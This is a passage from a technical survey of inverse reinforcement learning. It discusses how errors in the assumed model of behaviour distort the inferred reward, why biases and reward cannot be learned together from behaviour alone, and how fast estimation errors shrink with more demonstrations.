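Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assuming a rule that connects rewards to actions. Skalse and Abate ask how far the true rule can depart from the assumed one before the inferred reward is wrong. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the three usual models (an optimal agent and two kinds of softmax agent) and conclude that these models are robust to some departures but highly sensitive to others.

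Confusing the two kinds of softmax agent causes a fairly small error. Suppose the agent applies the softmax formula to its ordinary Q-values, but the observer believes it earns an entropy bonus. Up to potential shaping, the recovered reward is then too low in each state by −λ times the largest action log-probability there. This error ranges from zero, when the agent is certain what to do, to λ log|A|, when it is indifferent between all actions. In the two rooms, the error is 0.05 and 0.02.

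A wrong λ is also harmless within the observed environment, because it multiplies the reward by a constant, again up to shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies. Outside that environment, it can cause large errors. If the observer uses the true rewards for staying as an anchor but takes λ to be 2 instead of 1, the recovered reward for moving out of room 1 is 29.3 instead of −1.0.

Carelessness is a more realistic departure. Suppose the soft two-room agent plans exactly as before but chooses at random a tenth of the time. It now leaves room 2 on 6.6% of its visits, up from 1.8%, and stays in room 1 on 9.3%, up from 4.7%. These changes in behaviour are small, but the reward depends on the logarithm of each probability, which is most sensitive when the probability is small, and the staying anchor multiplies the error by ten. An observer unaware of the carelessness computes a reward of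 −8.2 for moving out of room 1, and so predicts that the agent would try a locked door about one time in 400. The agent would actually try it about three times in four.

Skalse and Abate describe experiments with similar results. Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that misjudging which options a person had can be catastrophic. Hong and colleagues (2023) add theoretical results, but they measure error by the Euclidean distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by that measure and very different in effect, or far apart and similar in effect. For example, shaping a reward with a large potential changes it a lot without changing what the agent does.

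### Learning the biases and the reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) derived several impossibility theorems about learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward, which we might try if an assumed model is unreliable. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, an algorithm that prefers the simplest combination of behaviour model and reward always faces degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the reward wrong.

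Such solutions are easy to construct. The agent that moves to room 2 and stays there may be rational and like what it is doing. It may also detest room 2 but always choose the worst action by its own preferences. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every state, so more observations of it can't show which is correct.

The true story is probably not the simplest, because it has to describe the person's real preferences and mistakes. Any correct account of the person's reward and biases lets us compute their policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit story is almost as simple as possible, because it consists of only the policy and a reward of zero.

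The solution is to add information from another source. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps, and concluded that this brings significant practical difficulties. Others build in findings from psychology. Evans and colleagues (2016) allow for people who discount roughly hyperbolically, and Singh and colleagues (2018) for people who are sensitive to risk. Neither approach contradicts the theorems, which concern an algorithm that has only the behaviour and a bias toward simplicity.

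### How fast the errors shrink with more data

Some errors disappear with more data, and recent papers establish how quickly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider problems with a fixed number of periods, an entropy-regularised learner and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They choose the weights under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score. Earlier bounds on the excess loss in such problems shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for two quantities.

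One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to what the expert does. If no weights reproduce the expert exactly, the result still applies to the amount by which this divergence exceeds that of the best available weights, but the learner then converges to the best approximation rather than to a true reward.

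The other is the squared error in the weights, so the error itself shrinks as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The measure counts each direction of error in proportion to the curvature of the loss in that direction. If some combination of features has no effect on behaviour, the loss is flat in that direction and an error there adds nothing to the measure. The theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that the expert visits every state. For the same reason, a fast rate doesn't make an unidentifiable reward identifiable. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

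Random transitions also make this procedure differ from maximum likelihood in a finite sample. The two differ by a term that measures the value of each state the expert reached minus the value it could have expected. With unlimited data this term averages to zero and the two agree. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the term can make maximum likelihood a non-convex problem, whereas their own procedure stays convex.

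van der Laan and colleagues drop the restriction to weighted features and ask for confidence intervals. Their targets are single numbers that depend on the reward, such as the return of some other policy. Differences between policies don't even require an anchor, because we can use log π(a|s) as the reward. For the soft two-room agent starting in room 1, moving to room 2 and staying there beats staying in room 1 forever by 30.27 under the true reward, and by 30.27 under log π. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

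The method estimates the policy and the kernel with any sufficiently accurate machine-learning tool, then corrects for the leading effect of the errors in those estimates. The resulting estimates have errors of order 1/√n and an approximately normal distribution, with the smallest variance that the assumptions allow. The assumptions include softmax behaviour, a known discount factor, and action probabilities that stay above a positive constant.

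An anchor that the agent rarely chooses needs a great deal of data, even when its reward is known exactly. After 1,000 visits to room 1, the observer has seen the agent stay about 47 times, and the estimated log-probability of staying has a standard error of about 0.14. If staying is the anchor, the standard error of V(1) is ten times as large, about 1.4.

A confidence interval accounts only for this sampling error. If the observer assumes a discount of 0.8 when the true discount is 0.9, the estimated reward for moving out of room 1 will approach −0.03, although the true reward is −1.02. More data will narrow the interval around the wrong value, and it will soon exclude the true reward.
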